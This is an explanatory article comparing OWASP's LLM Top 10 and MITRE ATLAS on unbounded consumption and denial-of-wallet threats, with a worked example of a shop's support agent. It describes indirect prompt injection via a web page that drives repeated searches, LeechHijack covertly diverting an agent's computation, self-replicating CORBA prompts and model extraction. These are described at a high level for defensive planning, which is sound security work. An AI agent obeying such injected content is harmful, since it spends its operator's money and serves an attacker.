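OWASP's lists have no legal force, but according to Respan, auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, and the lists appear in purchasing questionnaires, audit findings and companies' own engineering standards. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the latest edition in its first 48 hours. Documents that reuse the list's entries are better evidence of its use than downloads, which show little about what readers did with it.

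### Controls, code reviews and mappings

The research organisation RAND uses the OWASP list to justify security controls, labelling each control with the threats it addresses. Of its 23 controls for operating AI inside a company's internal products, six are labelled LLM04, Model Denial of Service, from the 2023 edition. They include request limits, firewalls, anomaly detection and active management of computing resources. None of the six is a spending cap, and OWASP's 2023 entry did not include one either. A company could therefore adopt all six and tell an auditor that it had covered LLM04 without having any limit on its spending.

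When a team at the University of Illinois asks for a review of an LLM application, the security staff typically begin by discussing questions based on the OWASP list with the team's senior developers. The university's *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* gives denial of wallet as an example of Unbounded Consumption, but the only two questions under that heading are how the team protects its model and whether the model contains a watermark. The page then refers readers to the questions under LLM04.

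In the page's 2025 numbering, LLM04 is Data and Model Poisoning, and its questions are about training data. The relevant questions, on input validation and volume limits, are in an appendix about the 2023 edition's LLM04. According to a note there, Model Denial of Service "dropped out" of the 2025 list, although OWASP had renamed and expanded it. A team that followed the page literally could finish its review of runaway costs without discussing any limits.

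Companies that test AI systems use the identifiers as labels. Respan's product, for example, attaches OWASP and ATLAS identifiers and a severity rating to each confirmed finding. Certification requirements also draw on both catalogues, and can cite Model Denial of Service and Unbounded Consumption as separate sources for the same threat to availability.

OWASP has tried to make this kind of reuse easier. The 2025 edition had framework links under each entry. The 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti lists:

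- three from MITRE (ATLAS, ATT&CK and the Common Weakness Enumeration);
- two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (its AI Risk Management Framework and the companion document on generative AI);
- three from OWASP itself (on agents, data security and vulnerability scoring);
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

The appendix lists the version of each framework it used, so a later change to ATLAS will not silently alter the mapping. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is a separate, larger resource that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

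Security teams can use a mapping between the catalogues to find related entries, but mapped entries aren't necessarily equivalent. OWASP's Unbounded Consumption covers outages, bills and model copying, so it corresponds to at least three ATLAS techniques. The catalogues also share sources. For Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), MITRE cites the 2025 OWASP list as its source on long inputs, long outputs and complex reasoning, and both organisations cite *Sponge Examples*. MITRE and OWASP may therefore be relying on the same evidence when they agree that a threat exists.

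### One support agent, six events

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent. The agent reads a customer's question, searches the web if necessary (for a courier's delivery rules, say), and writes an answer with a commercial model that the shop pays for by the token. A sensible security team would start by asking who or what can run up the shop's bill. Customers can do it through the chat box, and so can anyone who writes a web page that the agent might read. A thief with the shop's API key can do it without using the agent, and a programming error can do it with no outsider involved.

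Suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions and conversation. Each search adds 1,000 tokens, after which the agent sends everything to the model again and the model writes 100 tokens. At the earlier prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a question that needs two searches costs six cents. If a malicious web page causes the agent to run 200 searches, the same question costs $105, not counting search fees or any discount for repeated text. That is 100 times as many searches but 1,750 times the cost, because the agent resends its growing history after every search. A limit of 20 searches would cap the cost at $1.50.

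The table classifies this attack and five other events. Neither MITRE nor OWASP has published such a classification, so it is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Event | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | Control suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of short requests | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) or Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000), depending on intent | LLM06 | Request limits and quotas for each user |
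| A few very costly prompts | Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) or AML.T0029, depending on intent | LLM06 | Output caps that include hidden reasoning, and a budget for each user |
| Web page that causes repeated tool calls | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), then Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | LLM01 and LLM06 | Step limit and a budget for each conversation |
| Stolen API key used for the thief's own work | Outside Cost Harvesting; the loss fits Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | LLM06 | Key revocation and an enforced spending cap on the account |
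| Systematic querying to copy the model | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | LLM06 | Quotas, logs and less detailed model output |
| Runaway loop with no attacker | No technique | LLM06 | Circuit breaker and a budget for each conversation |

LLM06 appears in every row of the OWASP column. That helps a manager who wants to know whether the shop controls its use of the model, but a developer who receives a ticket marked only "LLM06:2026" cannot tell whether to shorten answers, replace a key or fix a loop. The ATLAS labels are much more specific, but in the first two rows the analyst has to guess whether the attacker wanted to cause an outage or run up the shop's bill.

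The runaway loop has no place in ATLAS because no attacker caused it. If the shop counts incidents by ATLAS technique, it will either omit the loop or record an attack that never happened. Overload without an attacker can be serious. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch of DeepSeek-R1 as an example, when heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than expected used up the available computing capacity and disrupted the service.

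Copying the model raises a different problem because the shop does not own it. The model's developer would bear most of the loss, but may see only heavy traffic from the shop, a paying customer. The shop is better placed to notice one visitor asking thousands of methodical questions. Both catalogues describe the threat, but their labels don't indicate which company should act.

*MITRE ATLAS*, a review on Felipe Penha's personal site, makes the related criticism that ATLAS is "heavily anchored in traditional Machine Learning (ML) attacks" and that many techniques are out of scope for companies that build on a commercial model's API and leave such problems to the provider. This is largely right for model extraction but not for Cost Harvesting, because the company using the API receives the bill. MITRE describes Cost Harvesting as especially relevant to pay-per-use platforms such as LLM APIs.

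### Identifiers that change meaning

Respan complains that reshuffling the OWASP list breaks existing work. Many controls, tests and questionnaires tied to the 2025 numbers now point to the wrong risk. Three numbers cause particular trouble for anyone researching denial of service.

| Identifier | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
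| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

RAND labels its controls with OWASP's 2023 risk numbers but leaves out the year. For example, it gives the label LLM10 to a software interface that stops people from copying a model's weights. In the current edition, LLM10 refers to the careless use of a model's output. RAND prints each risk's name beside its number, so a careful reader can tell which risk is meant, but not from a spreadsheet that keeps only the number.

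Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* swaps the numbers of two entries. It correctly reports that Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Improper Output Handling fell to tenth, but its table lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10 and Improper Output Handling as LLM06.

The full OWASP identifier does include the year, and OWASP has to reorder the list to keep the ranking meaningful. But it could have given each risk a permanent identifier, as MITRE does in ATLAS, and published the rank separately. Until it does, Respan's advice to record the edition with every finding is sound, and adding the risk's name takes almost no effort.

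An entry can change while its permanent identifier stays the same. A company that mapped its controls to AML.T0034 in 2025 still has a valid reference, but MITRE has since added an agentic sub-technique that those controls may not address. To find such gaps, the company has to reread the entry as well as check the identifier.

### No thresholds and no severity

OWASP's 2025 entry gives no figure for how much consumption counts as "unbounded". It tells developers to keep inputs within "reasonable size limits" and to prevent excessive use of resources. MITRE's descriptions of the two techniques give no figures either. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an unsigned online guide, says OWASP's list contains "risk descriptions, not control baselines", and that organisations cannot derive a test plan from it directly.

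No single token limit would suit every system, however. An answer of 2,000 tokens is more than enough for a question about a late parcel but too short for a long legal analysis. OWASP publishes a separate testing guide and a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, so the list does not need to cover testing or scoring. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an independent guide that draws on both catalogues, tells users to score likelihood and impact only after examining a system's architecture, controls and exposure.

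LatticeFlow turned the 2025 OWASP list into a framework of 40 controls with pass/fail evaluations. The company refined the controls against what vendors do, to keep them enforceable. That makes them practical, but a pass may show only that a system meets common practice, which could be poor on spending limits.

HackerDNA, a company that teaches offensive security, gives the most useful suggestion for testing, which is to measure how much computing work a single request can set off. The shop could multiply the highest cost of one question by the number of questions a customer may ask before a limit applies. If each customer can ask 30 questions a day, the malicious page could cost $3,150 per customer account without a limit on searches, and $45 with the limit of 20. The shop can compare those figures with its budget and decide how much it is willing to lose. HackerDNA also warns that denial-of-wallet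 tests spend the client's real money, so testers should agree on a limit in writing before they start.

ATLAS's maturity labels cannot fill this gap because they grade the evidence for a technique, not the damage it does. OWASP's ranks cannot fill it either. Unbounded Consumption's sixth place applies to LLM applications in general, while the shop's exposure depends on its prices, limits and tools. A team running a public chatbot with no login and a budget that grows automatically should probably rank Unbounded Consumption well above sixth, and a team running an internal tool with 20 users and a fixed monthly allowance could reasonably rank it last.

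### Missing links and old weaknesses

Another weakness is that D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, does not link Denial of AI Service to defences. On the technique's page, MITRE invites readers to contribute the "artifacts", the digital objects that would make this connection.

The gap does little practical harm, since ATLAS lists mitigations for the same technique. Filling it may take some thought, though, because a resource-heavy prompt arrives as an ordinary network request and uses up processor time or money. Linking the technique to network traffic would lead defenders towards filters, which are weak against such prompts. A link to something like a token quota or a billing account would help more, if D3FEND's model allows one.

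A more fundamental objection is that Unbounded Consumption repeats older entries. OWASP's 2023 list for APIs includes Unrestricted Resource Consumption (API4:2023), which covers missing limits on running time, memory and the number of operations in a request, and on spending for outside services that charge by use. OWASP therefore warned about uncapped bills in its API list three years before it recommended hard spending caps in its LLM list. MITRE's weakness list has an even broader entry, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400), which could apply to almost any software that can exhaust a resource.

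RAND's labels suggest that Model Denial of Service overlaps substantially with API4:2023. Five of the six RAND controls labelled Model Denial of Service also carry the API4:2023 label. The exception is continuous monitoring of a running model for unusual inputs or outputs. Respan similarly says that an API team will already know most of the controls in the 2026 entry.

The repetition is partly justified because the LLM entry shows developers where the familiar weakness now appears. In a conventional API, a developer can usually estimate the resources an operation will use before allowing it. With a language model, the length of the answer and the hidden reasoning becomes known only as the model produces them, and an agent may make another 50 calls halfway through a task. The imbalance between an attacker's effort and the resources it consumes is less new, because MITRE already describes it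 in general terms in a separate entry, CWE-405.

The shop should use one set of limits to address both API4:2023 and LLM06:2026, and test it once. If two teams work from separate checklists, the API team might cap requests and the AI team might cap tokens, while each assumes the other has capped the bill.

### Classifying by how the model behaves

Zhang and colleagues use a third classification, based on whether the excessive output still serves the original task and whether the model is still on course to stop. In "overthinking", the output stays relevant and the model stops normally, but only after much unnecessary reasoning or detail. In "unbounded drift", the model loses the task or its ability to stop, and typically falls into repetition or a self-reinforcing loop. Length alone does not distinguish the two. If one turns into the other, they classify the case by whatever mainly keeps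 the output going.

This scheme leaves out much that MITRE and OWASP include. Three of the shop's six events fall outside it, because a flood of short requests, a stolen key and systematic copying need no abnormal output. For the other three, the scheme can be more useful than either catalogue, because the model's behaviour affects which defence will work. A program that detects repetition can stop many cases of drift early without losing anything of value. It will do little about overthinking, where every sentence looks relevant, so for that the shop needs a cap or a budget, even though this will cut off some good answers. The survey classifies ThinkTrap as overthinking, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that stopping repetitive output helped only a little.

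The classifications disagree more sharply about attacks on agents. The survey includes LeechHijack, which adds extra work to an agent's reasoning so that the agent performs computation for the attacker while its visible answers look normal. Zhang and colleagues treat this like any other resource consumption attack. Under MITRE's definitions it is closer to resource hijacking, because the attacker wants the results of the computation, so it falls outside Cost Harvesting. In OWASP's 2026 list it would probably come under Unbounded Consumption as a manipulated workflow. The survey also covers CORBA, which fits MITRE's Agentic Resource Consumption far better because its prompts copy themselves from one agent to another and waste computing power for no other benefit.

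The shop may not be able to apply the survey's distinction to its own incidents. If the model's provider hides the reasoning, the shop sees only a normal answer and a large token count. The model may have produced relevant but excessive reasoning, or it may have entered a loop that eventually broke. The provider could tell which happened, but the shop has to rely on a token limit, which works in either case.
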